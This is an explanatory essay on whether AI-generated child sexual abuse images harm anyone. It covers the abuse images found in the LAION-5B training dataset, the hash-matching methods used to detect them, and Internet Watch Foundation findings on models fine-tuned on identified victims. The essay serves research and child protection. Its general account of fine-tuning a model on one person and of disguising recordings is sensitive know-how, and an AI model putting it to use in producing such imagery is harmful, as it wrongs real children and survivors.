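# Real child abuse imagery in image-model training data and the claim that generated images have no victim

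## The claim that a generated image has no victim

Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) means images and video that record the sexual abuse or exploitation of a real child. Sexual images of children that people make or alter with a generative model, a program that turns a written description into a picture, now circulate as well. These are usually called AI-generated CSAM. The term covers morphed images, which place an identifiable real child in a sexual scene that never took place, and wholly generated images, which show no identifiable real person. Some people claim that making or keeping a wholly generated image wrongs no one, though few would say the same of a photograph of abuse.

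The claim that a generated image has no victim often comes up in public discussion of AI-generated CSAM. A researcher who discussed the subject in a BBC interview in June 2023 found the claim in the comments under the video, and quotes some of them in The Critic's *Artificially Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material is not a victimless crime*. One commenter argued that if the programs stop actual abuse, "it's a victimless crime and shouldn't be illegal". 404 Media's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material Is Not a 'Victimless Crime'* describes a small group of people who raise the same question whenever such a case makes the news.

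Courts take the idea seriously too. In August 2026 the US Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit ruled that the First Amendment protects a person who privately keeps AI-made images of child sexual abuse at home, so long as they depict no real person. *When "Virtual" Abuse Has Real Victims* (Jankowicz, 2026) discusses that ruling alongside a lawsuit from the same month, in which a survivor of childhood abuse alleges that recordings of the abuse ended up in Grok, the model made by Elon Musk's company xAI, and that Grok now produces new images of it. The allegation is unproven, but in 2023 the Stanford researcher David Thiel found links to real CSAM in LAION-5B, a public dataset that developers had used to build image models.

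### The argument, premise by premise

People who make the claim seldom spell it out. Spelled out, it runs like this:

1. Conduct may be condemned or banned only if it harms or wrongs someone.
2. A wholly generated image depicts no real child.
3. Nobody used a child in making it.
4. Its later effects on children are too uncertain to count.

The last three premises imply that the image has no victim. Together with the first premise, this implies that there is no ground for condemning or banning it.

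That first premise comes from John Stuart Mill, who argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may use power over a person against their will only to prevent harm to others. He applied this to both legal penalties and the pressure of public opinion. The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg later defined harm more precisely. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Limits of Law*, he counts a setback to someone's interests as harm only if it results from another person's wrongful act. Losing a tennis championship to a better player is therefore a setback but not a harm. Feinberg also accepts serious offence to others as a ground for criminal law, but he rejects immorality as a ground when an act neither harms nor offends. The view that immorality alone can justify criminal law is called legal moralism.

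These distinctions matter for deciding whether the revulsion nearly everyone feels at the images justifies a ban. The legal scholar Suzanne Ost considered this question in *Criminalising Fabricated Images of Child Pornography* (2010), which examines a new British offence of possessing non-photographic images. She grants that people are profoundly offended. But someone disgusted merely to know that another person keeps such a picture at home is offended on behalf of a moral principle, and has not been wronged. So for a follower of Mill or Feinberg, disgust at private possession is no reason for a ban. A legal moralist can reply that premise 1 is false, in which case the image may be a proper object of the criminal law even if it has no victim.

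Premise 1 covers wronging as well as harming, and the addition matters. Benn (2025), in *Deepfakes, Pornography, and Consent*, argues that making a sexual image of a person without consent wrongs that person, whether or not harm follows. Benn's example is a couple filmed having sex by a hidden camera in a rented holiday flat. They consented to the sex, and the wrong lies in the recording. If Benn is right, showing that nobody was harmed is not enough to establish that a generated image has no victim.

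Premise 2 is true by definition, since a wholly generated image is one that shows no identifiable person. The only possible error is in applying it, and that error is common. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff, 2025) collects reports of people using image models to depict known abuse victims, child celebrities and classmates. The claim does not cover any of those images. Ost makes the same distinction, arguing that the harm principle covers images that derive from real abuse or show a recognisable child, but is harder to apply to the possession of completely fabricated ones.

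The evidence on premise 4 is poor. When the British government proposed its offence in 2007, it conceded that it knew of no specific research linking fantasy images to offences against children. Ó Ciardha and colleagues mention population studies in which easier access to pornography was associated with lower rates of sexual offending, but point out that such natural experiments are hard to interpret. They contrast these with a 2022 study by Insoll and colleagues, which found that among users of CSAM, heavier use and more extreme material were associated with a greater likelihood of seeking contact with children. Because this is a correlation among people who already view abuse images, we can learn little from it about how a generated picture affects someone who has never seen such images.

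Some later effects are less speculative. Offenders use fabricated pictures to blackmail children, and investigators lose time working out whether a realistic picture shows a child in danger. But these effects come from images that circulate, so Arnet (2024), in *Deepfake Porn and the Pervert's Dilemma*, makes containment a condition of the whole defence. Premise 4 is strongest for a picture that never leaves its maker's computer, which is roughly the situation the Seventh Circuit ruling protects. A defender of the victimlessness claim need only say that nobody knows how generated images affect abuse, not that they *prevent* it, as the YouTube commenter thought.

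That leaves premise 3, which for a long time hardly needed stating, because someone could draw an imaginary child with a pencil or a graphics program without involving a real one. Ost could therefore infer that if an image depicts no real child, its creation harms no actual child. The US Supreme Court reasoned in a similar way in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), when it struck down a ban on virtual images made without the abuse of any real child. Training data undermines that inference, because a picture can show no real person even though the program that made it depends on photographs of real people.

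Finding abuse images in a dataset leaves the other three premises unchanged. It does not refute Mill, make anyone recognisable in a generated picture, or add evidence about later offending. It does undermine a comparison that Arnet reports, in which a machine-made substitute looks far preferable wherever the worst harms of pornography arise in its production. That comparison works only if production starts when the user types a request, but it starts much earlier.

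### How an image model comes about

Developers begin by collecting enormous numbers of captioned pictures. Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) describe the process in unusual detail in *LAION-5B*. They started from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and extracted links to images that came with alt text, the short description a web author supplies for readers who cannot see the picture. They downloaded each picture and ran it and its text through CLIP, an OpenAI model that converts each into a list of numbers. They scored how well the words fit the picture by the cosine of the angle between the two lists. They discarded English pairs that scored below 0.28 and all others below 0.26, which cut some 50 billion candidates to 5.85 billion.

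The released files contain web addresses, captions and scores but no images, so anyone training on the dataset must download the images from those addresses. A high score means that the caption matches the image. The score does not indicate who is in the image, who took it or whether anyone agreed to its use. Schuhmann and colleagues tried to filter out illegal content but warned that harmful images would probably still get through.

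Collections of this size are still normal. *Mage-Flow* (2026) started from roughly 10 billion pairs and kept about 1.3 billion. A person who looked at one of those 1.3 billion every second, without sleeping, would need 41 years. Developers therefore filter with software. The *Ovis-Image Technical Report* (2025), for example, describes mixing web, licensed and synthetic pictures and screening out content that fails "basic safety and policy requirements". Collection is the first point at which someone can wrong a real person, because a developer may take in a photograph of a child's abuse, or an ordinary family snapshot, without the consent of anyone in it.

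Training then sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine its outputs. Most current image generators are diffusion models. A training program takes a picture, say of a lighthouse, adds random noise to it, and has the model estimate that noise from the noisy picture and its caption. The program compares the estimate with the noise it added, adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats the process with another picture. After a vast number of these corrections, the model can start from pure noise and remove it step by step to produce an image of a lighthouse that nobody ever photographed.

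Training produces a base model, a general model that can render most things. It contains the accumulated effect of many small adjustments, some of them contributed by each training photograph, rather than a folder of pictures. If using a photograph of a child's abuse as raw material wrongs that child, that use takes place during training.

The developer may then keep the weights on its own servers or release them for anyone to download. Schuhmann and colleagues report that the makers of Stable Diffusion, a publicly available model, trained it on subsets of LAION-5B. A release is hard to take back because, as Ó Ciardha and colleagues point out, no central authority can restrict what people do with their copies. In a 2024 Stanford Law School podcast, *The Legal & Technical Challenges of Computer-Generated CSAM*, Thiel said that significant changes to a generative model used to cost at least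 thousands of dollars, and that people can now make explicit imagery on a home computer, out of reach of any company's filters. If the training wronged a child, releasing the weights spreads the product of that wrong, even though it shows no one the child's photograph.

Anyone with a copy of the model can fine-tune it, which means training it further on a small set of pictures. For example, a hobbyist can use photographs of a family's dog to get a model to draw that dog in new scenes. The method works equally well on a person's face, and the target can be a real child. This differs morally from the first step because a developer who collects billions of links may not know that a particular child is among them, whereas a person who fine-tunes a model on pictures of one child has chosen that child.

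In the last step, generation, a user types a prompt and the model removes noise in the direction the words indicate. The model can combine things that did not appear together in its training data. For example, a model trained on pictures of apples and pictures of armchairs can produce an armchair shaped like an apple. Ó Ciardha and colleagues warn that, for the same reason, a model trained on innocent pictures of children and on adult pornography may be able to combine them unless its developers guard against it. At this step the user can wrong a child who is recognisable in the picture and anyone the picture is later used against.

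So one cannot tell from an output what its model was trained on. A model is abuse-trained if its training data included real CSAM at any stage, and clean otherwise. Every stage matters because a model can be trained on another model's output or fine-tuned later. *Nemotron-Labs-VisualCreation* (2026) used about 374 million captioned images in one phase of training, of which about 48 million were generated by another model, Z-Image. Nothing suggests that either model was trained on abuse images, but checking all 326 million of the web images would not reveal what Z-Image had learned from. A copy of a clean model also becomes abuse-trained if someone fine-tunes it on real CSAM, even if it keeps the original's name. Premise 3 therefore has to be judged for a particular set of weights.

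### Whom the image shows, whose images made it possible, whom it affects

Critics of the claim that a generated image has no victim often give several answers at once. RC Trust's *Artificial does not mean harmless*, an October 2026 notice from a German research centre, mentions problematic training data, manipulated pictures of real children and new abusive content in a single sentence, then discusses in the next paragraph whether such material prevents or contributes to offences. These points are all worth raising, but they bear on different premises, so answering one premise leaves the others unanswered.

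Jankowicz complains that the Seventh Circuit seemingly ignored the harm that the suit against xAI acknowledges, but the two cases concern different kinds of image. The plaintiff in the xAI suit says that Grok produces images of her own abuse, while the Seventh Circuit was considering images that show no real person. The cases overlap only on training, and only if the model that produced the images in the criminal case was trained on images of a real child's abuse.

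Benn argues that a picture can be "of us" in two ways. We may be identifiable in it, or it may have a material connection to us because it derives from a photograph made by light from our bodies. A blurred photograph of your feet is therefore a photograph of you even if you could not recognise it yourself. The first connection concerns whom an image shows, while the second, traced back through a model, concerns whose images made it possible. Effects on third parties are a separate question. A man who uses a picture to groom a child wrongs that child whatever the picture shows and however he got it, and Benn observes that he would also wrong the child if he used sweets instead.

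Training data involves the material connection, but relying on that connection may count too many people as victims. Benn accepts that the chain between a person and a picture can weaken until it breaks, for instance where a single pixel of someone's photograph supplies a skin colour, but leaves open where the break comes. In a footnote on image generators, Benn adds that if the chain never breaks, anyone whose pictures helped to train a model could object when somebody uses it to make any pornography at all. Every generated sexual image would then have many millions of victims, most of whom had only posted ordinary photos. Anyone who uses training data to argue against premise 3 needs to explain why a photograph of abuse is different.

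Defenders of the premise can reply in two ways. They can say that "used in making it" is ambiguous, because someone used the child to make the model, perhaps wrongly, but nobody used the child to make this picture. A critic must then defend an "inheritance claim", that an output carries the harm or wrong involved in the images its model was trained on. Or defenders can concede the point about models trained on abuse images and claim only that the outputs of other models have no victim. This second reply is safer but covers much less, because developers filter their data inconsistently, old unfiltered models remain easy to find, and a person who keeps such an image can rarely show which sort of model it came from.

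## What was found in the LAION-5B dataset

David Thiel's study of LAION-5B, published on 20 December 2023, gave reason to doubt that image models produced CSAM only by combining adult pornography with ordinary photographs of children. Thiel was chief technologist at the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied harms from online technology. Until late 2023, people who studied AI-generated CSAM thought that models worked this way, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse*. If that were the full explanation, a model could produce CSAM without having any connection to an abused child.

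### How Thiel searched

In June 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory and the child-safety organisation Thorn published *Generative ML and CSAM*, a report on how people were using freely available models to make abuse imagery. An AI researcher, Alex Champandard, then told Thiel that he had come across a LAION-5B entry whose caption seemed to describe child exploitation. Thiel told Hendrix (2023), in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, that the first sample of links the team tested produced no matches. But it led them to ask how anyone could find out whether the dataset contained such material, and they began a systematic search in September 2023.

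US law bars most institutions from viewing CSAM even for research, so the researchers relied mainly on hash matching. A program reduces a picture to a short fingerprint, called a hash, and compares it with the hashes of images that child-protection analysts have already identified. A cryptographic hash depends on every byte of the file, so it changes completely if someone saves the picture at slightly lower quality. Thiel's main tool, Microsoft's PhotoDNA, uses perceptual hashes, which depend on what the picture looks like and stay nearly the same after such a change. Accepting near matches requires setting a threshold for similarity, and a loose threshold will also catch pictures that have nothing to do with abuse. Neither kind of hash can identify an image that is not already on a list.

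PhotoDNA's service accepts about five queries a second by default, so checking all 5.85 billion entries would take 37 years. LAION had already run a classifier to estimate how likely each picture was to be sexually explicit, and Thiel started with the entries it had rated as likely. He sent PhotoDNA only the web addresses. The service fetched and fingerprinted the pictures, and Stanford stored none of them.

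Thiel passed the matches to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P), whose analysts may lawfully view such images. They could confirm a match, reject it, or record that they could not judge the person's age. Thiel needed their verdicts because he next used the confirmed images to search for similar ones. He told Hendrix that a random photo among them, such as one of a toaster, would have spoiled the results.

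The similarity search used the lists of numbers that CLIP computes for pictures. Pictures of similar subjects get similar lists, so a search that starts from a picture of one lighthouse finds pictures of other lighthouses. These neighbours were only candidates, so Thiel ran them through PhotoDNA too. MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse* gives figures for one segment of the dataset. The first pass there found 27 matches. Those matches had 2,773 neighbours, of which about 1,954 still led to a picture. PhotoDNA matched 88 of these pictures, or about one in 22, which more than quadrupled the total for the segment. The 88 matches came from 43 distinct images, some of which appeared as many as eight times.

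Thiel added two more checks. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearinghouse for reports of child sexual exploitation, gave him access to its list of cryptographic hashes. Thorn supplied a classifier that estimates whether a picture is CSAM even if it is not on any list, and C3P looked at the pictures the classifier rated highest. According to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, the researchers viewed no abuse content. They reported the addresses to NCMEC and C3P, which can press to have the images removed.

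### How many images

Researchers examined more than 32 million entries in the dataset, according to The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023). They found 3,226 suspected instances of CSAM, of which outside analysts validated 1,008. Both figures count entries, and some images appear in more than one entry, so the number of distinct images is smaller. Nobody has published the number of children in them.

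*Researchers uncover child abuse imagery in popular AI training dataset* (David, 2023), a story in The Verge, gives a different figure of "at least 1,679 illegal images". *LAION and the Challenges of Preventing AI-Generated CSAM* (Gupta, 2024) attributes the same number to Stanford. Neither explains where the number comes from. It matches neither the suspected nor the validated count, and the reason for the discrepancy remains unclear. The abstract of *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) mentions only "many hundreds of instances of known CSAM", along with new candidates that outside parties then verified.

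The 3,226 suspected entries make up about one in 1.8 million of the dataset's 5.85 billion entries, and the validated ones about one in 5.8 million. Among the 32 million entries that the team examined, the rate was far higher, roughly one in 10,000 if they included all the suspected ones. But Thiel had chosen many of those entries because they seemed likely to contain abuse images, so we can't apply that rate to the whole dataset.

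Thiel calls the count "inherently a significant undercount" and gives four reasons. The industry's hash lists are incomplete, so an abuse image that no analyst had catalogued would usually go undetected. Many links had died. Thiel had no access to the images LAION originally downloaded, so could not check what those dead links had shown. LAION's classifier also makes mistakes, and if it rated an abuse image as harmless, the image probably never entered the sample.

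The dead links matter most for judging the models, because a developer who downloaded the pictures in 2022 could have trained on photographs that had vanished before anyone looked for them. About 30 per cent of the addresses Thiel checked no longer worked. If they had led to abuse images as often as the live ones did, the true count would be about 43 per cent higher, and Thiel expects links to abuse images to die faster than most. He told Hendrix that the real number might be 30 to 50 per cent above what he could analyse, and that his gut feeling was two to five times. Five times the number he found would still be under three per million entries in the dataset.

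Outside analysts had confirmed only 1,008 of the entries when Thiel published, so that is the secure minimum. Most of the other 2,218 may well be genuine matches, since Stanford says that C3P confirmed matches "where possible", which suggests that it could not check them all. But PhotoDNA sometimes matches the wrong picture.

The proportion of abuse images in the dataset, roughly one in a million, matters for what a model learns, but much less for premise 3, that nobody used a child in making the image. If using a photograph of a child's abuse as training data wrongs that child, the five billion other pictures in the dataset do not lessen the wrong.

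### From links to trained models

LAION-5B contains only links, so LAION could truthfully say that it distributed no images. But anyone who downloads the linked images for training has copies of them. Thiel wrote that holding a LAION-5B dataset "populated even in late 2023", meaning one whose images had been downloaded, implied possessing thousands of illegal images. He told 404 Media that anyone who had downloaded the full dataset had CSAM "unless you took some extraordinary measures to stop it". It is much less certain whether such a person has committed a crime. Thiel told Hendrix that the laws usually address something more intentional than a thousand images among nearly six billion, and that nobody was quite sure how they applied.

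The evidence that developers trained on these pictures is strongest for the earliest versions of Stable Diffusion. Thiel told Hendrix that its makers used subsets that were a broad cross-section of LAION-5B, including the material that LAION's classifier had marked as explicit, where he found most of the CSAM. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026) adds that Stability AI, the company behind the series, trained the earliest versions on LAION-Aesthetics, a selection of LAION's pictures based on an automatic score for attractiveness. Some abuse images therefore very likely reached these models, but this is an inference from the make-up of the dataset, since Thiel had no record of which pictures each developer had downloaded and kept.

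Stability AI disputed part of this account, telling The Register that it had trained its own models on a filtered subset of the dataset and that another company, Runway, had released Stable Diffusion 1.5, the version the study focused on most. It would not say whether the filtered subset contained any CSAM. The developers of version 2.0 had added filters meant to keep unsafe images out of the training data. These filters make it more likely that the model was trained without CSAM, but no outsider has shown that they caught everything.

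We know less about other companies' models. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) lists Midjourney and Google's Imagen, alongside Stable Diffusion, as models whose makers disclose training on subsets of LAION-5B. Google denies this for Imagen and told 404 Media that it had used only LAION-400M, a smaller and earlier dataset, and only for a first research model that it never released. Thiel did not search LAION-400M for CSAM, though LAION withdrew that dataset too.

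Since then developers have disclosed less. Stability AI's description of its 2024 model Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, quoted in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, mentions only "a wide variety of data, including synthetic data and filtered publicly available data". Outsiders can't tell from this whether the data included any LAION pictures. Thiel suspects that closed models have the same problem to varying degrees, and points out that he could examine LAION-5B only because LAION had published it. So the best evidence concerns the most open developers, and the lack of evidence about the others doesn't show that their data was clean.

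The study also does not establish that any particular output depends on these pictures, because Thiel searched a dataset and did not experiment on a model. Measuring what the abuse images contributed would require comparing the outputs of a model trained with them and a model trained without them. Thiel writes that the presence of CSAM does not necessarily mean that it "drastically influences the output of the model" beyond the model's ability to combine sexual activity and children. He thinks it "likely does still exert influence", and worries particularly about repeated copies, which could reinforce the images of specific victims. This expectation is reasonable given how training works, but untested in his study.

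The older theory may still be mostly right. Thiel told Hendrix that the early models could produce abuse imagery because their training data combined CSAM, pictures of children and pictures of adult sexual activity. A model trained without any photographs of abuse might have had much the same ability. Defenders of the claim that generated images have no victim can no longer credibly say that the early Stable Diffusion models were made without photographs of abused children, but they can still say that a given picture would have come out the same without those photographs.

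### Earlier warnings and LAION's reply

People had raised concerns about illegal material in LAION's data before the discovery. In 2021 a researcher asked on LAION's public chat server how the group dealt with such material. The lead engineer, Richard Vencu, answered that they had tried to remove it but "there's no guarantee all of them are out", according to 404 Media. In August 2022 someone reported a suspicious entry to Hugging Face, a site that hosted copies of the dataset. A LAION engineer replied seven months later that the link was dead and they had removed it anyway. Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023) reports that developers had been flagging some of the images in online forums since April 2023.

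After Champandard's posts, Hugging Face's chief ethics scientist, Margaret Mitchell, wrote that people had spent a lot of time and energy trying to find CSAM and had found none. LAION's founder, Christoph Schuhmann, told Bloomberg in 2023 that he knew of none in LAION-5B but had not reviewed the data in great depth. Thiel described all the earlier evidence to Hendrix as anecdotal. People who saw a suspicious caption could not lawfully search for the image it accompanied, so it remained unclear whether the dataset contained CSAM.

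Gupta recounts that when LAION submitted its paper to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, reviewers raised severe ethical concerns about copyrighted and harmful material. The conference's ethics reviewers still recommended acceptance, arguing that the dataset would circulate anyway, and the paper won an award.

These warnings bear on blame, because by 2022 LAION's engineers knew that photographs of abused children might be among their billions of links.

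LAION replied on 19 December 2023, the day before Stanford published its study. According to Gizmodo, LAION had received an advance copy. LAION (2023) said that its datasets offer only links to the public web and that it had built "rigorous filters" to remove illegal content before release. It said it was working with the Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation that finds and removes CSAM, and would take the datasets down temporarily "in an abundance of caution". It also invited the Stanford researchers to help improve the filters. After a discussion with Hamburg's data protection commissioner, it added that European privacy law required the immediate deletion of such data. LAION released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024.

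Thiel gives LAION some credit for its filters. Its classifier for explicit content helped his search and let developers exclude such pictures. But for material involving children, LAION had relied on a list of words and a model that measured how well each picture matched them. Thiel told Hendrix that some of the words made little sense for the purpose because they were legal terms, and a model trained on captions can't recognise a legal category. He said LAION could have filtered out every known abuse image while assembling the dataset if it had consulted a child-safety organisation. Even a thorough check would have missed images that nobody had yet put on a list.

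Part of the fault lies with the websites that hosted the images. Many of the links led to large, ordinary sites that scan uploads for known CSAM, but these sites usually check a picture only when somebody uploads it. A picture posted before a site began scanning stays up, as does one that analysts identify only later. LAION's source material went back a decade or more, so it included links to images those checks had missed. Thiel suggested that the sites also scan the images they already host.

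### Later finds in other training data

Thiel's team scanned only LAION's data, as Fortune (2023) noted, and the evidence about other collections is thinner than some headlines suggest. CommonPool, another huge collection of web pictures, overlaps heavily with LAION-5B because both draw on the same source. *From Pixels to Prose* (2024) describes how the makers of PixelProse, a captioned dataset, ran a sample of CommonPool through PhotoDNA and deleted all 92 matches. A Google service flagged none of the 92, and the makers concluded that they were probably false positives. This is weak evidence either way, because no analyst with authority to view the pictures seems to have determined what they were. The evidence about NudeNet, a collection that developers use to build nudity detectors, is much firmer. C3P reported in 2025 that its analysts had confirmed abuse images in it.

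In July 2025 the New York Times reported that NCMEC had received 485,000 reports of AI-related CSAM in six months, 380,000 of them from Amazon. Journalists and politicians took this to mean that huge numbers of images were being generated. In January 2026 Bloomberg found that Amazon had been scanning web pictures and videos that it meant to use for training, and had reported whatever matched a list of known CSAM. Pfefferkorn, in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, traces the confusion to NCMEC's reporting form, which had a single box marked "Generative AI". A company might tick it for a generated image, for a user's request or, as Amazon did, for a match in training data. At least 78 per cent of the AI reports from those six months therefore involved no generated image.

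*Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training* (2026), a Bloomberg story published in The Star, quoted the head of NCMEC's reporting line calling the volume "really an outlier". Amazon had deliberately set its matching loosely to miss as little as possible. Amazon says in its transparency report for 2025 that it filed 1,098,047 reports about training data that year, and that human reviewers later judged 99.60 per cent of them to be false positives. The reviewers verified 4,376 as CSAM, and Amazon withdrew the other 1,093,671.

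Even 4,376 confirmed items is more than four times the number that analysts validated in LAION-5B. Amazon says it scanned "billions" of items but gives no figure. If that means between two and ten billion, the rate is between 0.4 and 2.2 per million, about what Thiel found and estimated for LAION. This rough agreement may be partly chance, but it fits the idea that any large unfiltered sweep of the web brings in some photographs of abuse.

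Amazon's false positives are a good reason not to treat a raw count of hash matches as a count of abuse images. But they cannot be used to estimate the error rate among Thiel's unvalidated entries, because Amazon chose an unusually loose setting.

Amazon also says it removed all the flagged items before training its models. If so, those models were not trained on the 4,376 pictures and videos, though the training data could still have included abuse images that were not on any list. Finding CSAM in data a company has collected therefore does not show that a model was trained on it. Developers had already trained and released models using LAION-5B when CSAM was found in it.

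Other companies have made similar finds, but few details are public. NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) counts more than 12,000 reports of CSAM in AI training data in 2025, excluding those from Amazon. The number of images may differ, because one report can cover several files and several companies may have reported the same picture. NCMEC does not say how many of the reports human reviewers have checked, which companies sent them, or whether the companies found the images before or after training a model.

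## Models fine-tuned on images of identified victims

Abuse images also enter models when someone deliberately fine-tunes one on pictures of a known victim, usually to generate new pictures of the same child. The claim that a generated image has no victim doesn't apply to most of these new pictures, because they show a real person. But some fine-tuned models produce pictures that don't resemble anyone, and those are harder to judge.

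### Why a few pictures are enough

A base model has already learned from pictures of a huge number of strangers how a face changes with angle, light and expression. Fine-tuning only has to add what is particular to one subject, such as a cat with a torn ear. Training works as it did for the base model, except that every picture shows the same cat. The torn ear appears in all of them, so the corrections it causes to the model add up, while those caused by the changing backgrounds largely cancel out. Because the base model has already learned to draw snow, the fine-tuned model can draw this cat in snow even if nobody ever photographed it there.

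A single picture among the billions in LAION-5B has far less pull, and nobody has shown that any particular output depends on it. When a model is fine-tuned on one person, the dependence is plain, because without those pictures the model could not draw that person. (The exception is a child so famous that the base model knew the face already.)

Fine-tuning can also store its changes in a small separate file, leaving the base model's weights untouched. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Harm without limits* (2026) points out that such files are easy to copy and use offline, so taking one off a website doesn't remove the copies people already have. The base model's developer may never have handled a picture of the child.

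### What the Internet Watch Foundation found

The foundation runs a British hotline for reports of CSAM, and its analysts can legally search for and view the material. It began monitoring AI imagery in early 2023 and published its first report on it that October. By then, its analysts had seen people use AI tools to make new images from recordings of survivors the analysts recognised. The new images were often more extreme than the originals.

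The Internet Watch Foundation's *The horror and the heartbreak* (2024) draws on a second report, published in July 2024, to tell the story of a survivor the foundation calls Olivia. Someone she trusted abused her from the age of about three until she was eight, and police rescued her in 2013. Images of the abuse had spread so widely that the foundation's analysts were still seeing her every day in 2018. A visitor to a dark-web forum later asked whether anyone had made a model of her yet. Somebody had, and analysts found it free to download when Olivia was approaching her twenties.

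Another forum user had shared a page of links to fine-tuned models for 128 named victims. That number covers only one person's list, so it doesn't show how many other victims people have made models of. The foundation also doesn't describe what each model was trained on. A model's file sometimes keeps the names or captions of its training pictures, but makers can remove them. In Olivia's case, it is fairly safe to infer that the training pictures showed her abuse, since strangers presumably know her face only from recordings of it.

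The foundation complained in 2024 that the model of Olivia was legal in Britain. The government has since proposed an offence covering such models, and EU negotiators reached an agreement in June 2026 that also addresses them, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *IWF welcomes political agreement on recast of EU Directive* (2026).

*Harm without limits*, published in March 2026, suggests that the practice has become routine in some places. In December 2025 analysts examined one dark-web forum and found 202 models on offer. Some reproduced identified victims, some reproduced child actors, influencers or young sports celebrities, and others depicted a type of body or act rather than a specific person. The Internet Watch Foundation gives no breakdown, so the 202 can't be treated as a count of children or compared with the 128 to show growth. Its analysts believe the person who shared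 the list of 128 is still active.

The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* reports that analysts found subscription sites where customers could choose among AI models of children and generate their own pictures. Some of the models were clearly based on known victims.

### What the hotline's figures count

The Internet Watch Foundation has published several totals for 2025, which differ mostly because they cover different things. Its *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* lists 491 reports, and because one report can lead to many items, these contained 8,029 criminal items: 4,586 still images and 3,443 videos. Analysts assessed another 82 items, such as drawings, under a separate law because they did not look like photographs. In January 2026 the foundation gave the number of videos as 3,440, presumably an early count.

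The Belgian broadcaster BRF reported in October 2026 that the foundation had assessed 6,310 AI-generated images in the first six months of the year, 40 per cent more than in the whole of 2025. BRF's *Immer mehr KI-Bilder von Kindesmissbrauch im Netz* gives the 2025 total as 4,512, which is 74 fewer than the foundation's annual figure. The reason for the difference is unclear, but 6,310 is still 38 per cent above the foundation's figure.

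Comparing with 2025 exaggerates the growth in still images, because 2025 was a low year for them. The Internet Watch Foundation counts 15,036 AI-generated items over 2024 and 2025 together, which leaves about 7,000 for 2024, all but 13 of them stills. The number of stills therefore fell by about a third in 2025, while videos rose from 13 to 3,443. Analysts think people may have switched to video as free video models appeared. If the second half of 2026 matches the first, the year's total of stills will be nearly three times that of 2025 but only about 80 per cent above that of 2024. The 2024 baseline is itself uncertain, since The Decoder gave 245 reports and more than 7,600 items for that year, whereas the foundation's later data give 193 reports.

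All these totals combine public reports with material the hotline's analysts find by searching, so a change in where the analysts search can change the totals. Analysts can't look behind paywalls or into encrypted spaces, as Euronews' *‘Infinite violations’* (2026) notes, and they never see what people keep on their own computers. They also record a picture as AI-generated only when its source or metadata indicates it, according to *Harm without limits*, so they may count a realistic fake as a photograph. The figures are therefore a minimum for what is online and a poor guide to how fast it is growing. In 2025, AI-generated pictures made up about 1 per cent of the 449,298 criminal images the hotline recorded.

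For the question of victims, the more serious limitation is that the published totals do not separate images of known victims from images that depict no real child. The foundation breaks the totals down by severity, sex and age, and warns that the same child may appear many times. It says that analysts "often" see new imagery of well-known victims, but gives no figure. The analysts' expertise may also skew this impression. They have spent years looking at images of Olivia and can recognise her at once in a scene that never happened. They cannot recognise any victim in a picture that resembles no real child, even if its maker trained the model on recordings of several victims.

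### A past victim in a new scene

A new image of Olivia is a morphed image, so premise 2 of the argument, that the picture depicts no real child, is false in this case. If the maker trained the model on recordings of her abuse, premise 3, that nobody used a child in making the picture, is also false. The claim that generated images have no victim therefore does not apply to such a picture.

The picture still shows Olivia as the child she was, even though she is now an adult and the new scene is fiction. Fine-tuned models sometimes produce poor likenesses, and a face that no one could recognise arguably depicts no one. This objection has some force for a picture found without context, but much less where the maker offers the model under a victim's name, as with the list of 128, because people then use it to get pictures of that victim and pass them on as such.

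Survivors have said little in public about fine-tuned models specifically. The foundation tells Olivia's story without quoting her. It does quote a survivor known as Megan, who spoke to the Guardian in 2024, more than ten years after her abuse. She feared that manipulated images of her "could give the false impression it was not harmful", or that she had enjoyed it. Her fear differs from the familiar complaint that recordings never stop circulating, because a generated picture can misrepresent the abuse that a recording shows, and strangers may believe the picture.

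Megan was describing something that could happen, and did not say that anyone had made a model of her. A larger body of testimony comes from a 2017 survey of survivors by the Canadian Centre for Child Protection. Nearly 70 per cent said they constantly feared that someone who had seen the images would recognise them, and 30 per cent said this had already happened. The Internet Watch Foundation cites these answers to support its view that generated and recorded images affect children in the same way. The survey predates these models, so it cannot fully support that view, but the fear of recognition applies to any picture in which a stranger could recognise the survivor.

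BRF reports that offenders often use AI to alter real recordings until nobody could recognise them, and the foundation's analysts have watched forum members discuss doing this to avoid identification. The result may show no identifiable person, so premise 2 appears to hold. But premise 3 fails because the picture started as a recording of one particular child's abuse, which gives it what Benn calls a material connection to that child. If anything, disguising the child makes matters worse, since police may then be unable to trace a victim who is still in danger.

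### A child nobody has abused

Many of the children in these pictures have never been sexually abused. The forum's models of child actors and young athletes require no recordings of abuse, only ordinary photographs like those that film studios and parents publish. The foundation says some newer models can produce a convincing likeness without fine-tuning, from a picture the user supplies.

Premise 2 fails here too, even if the model was trained on no abuse images, since the picture shows a real child. Removing every abuse image from LAION-5B would not have protected a girl whose classmate feeds her holiday photo into such a program, because the resulting image itself makes her a victim.

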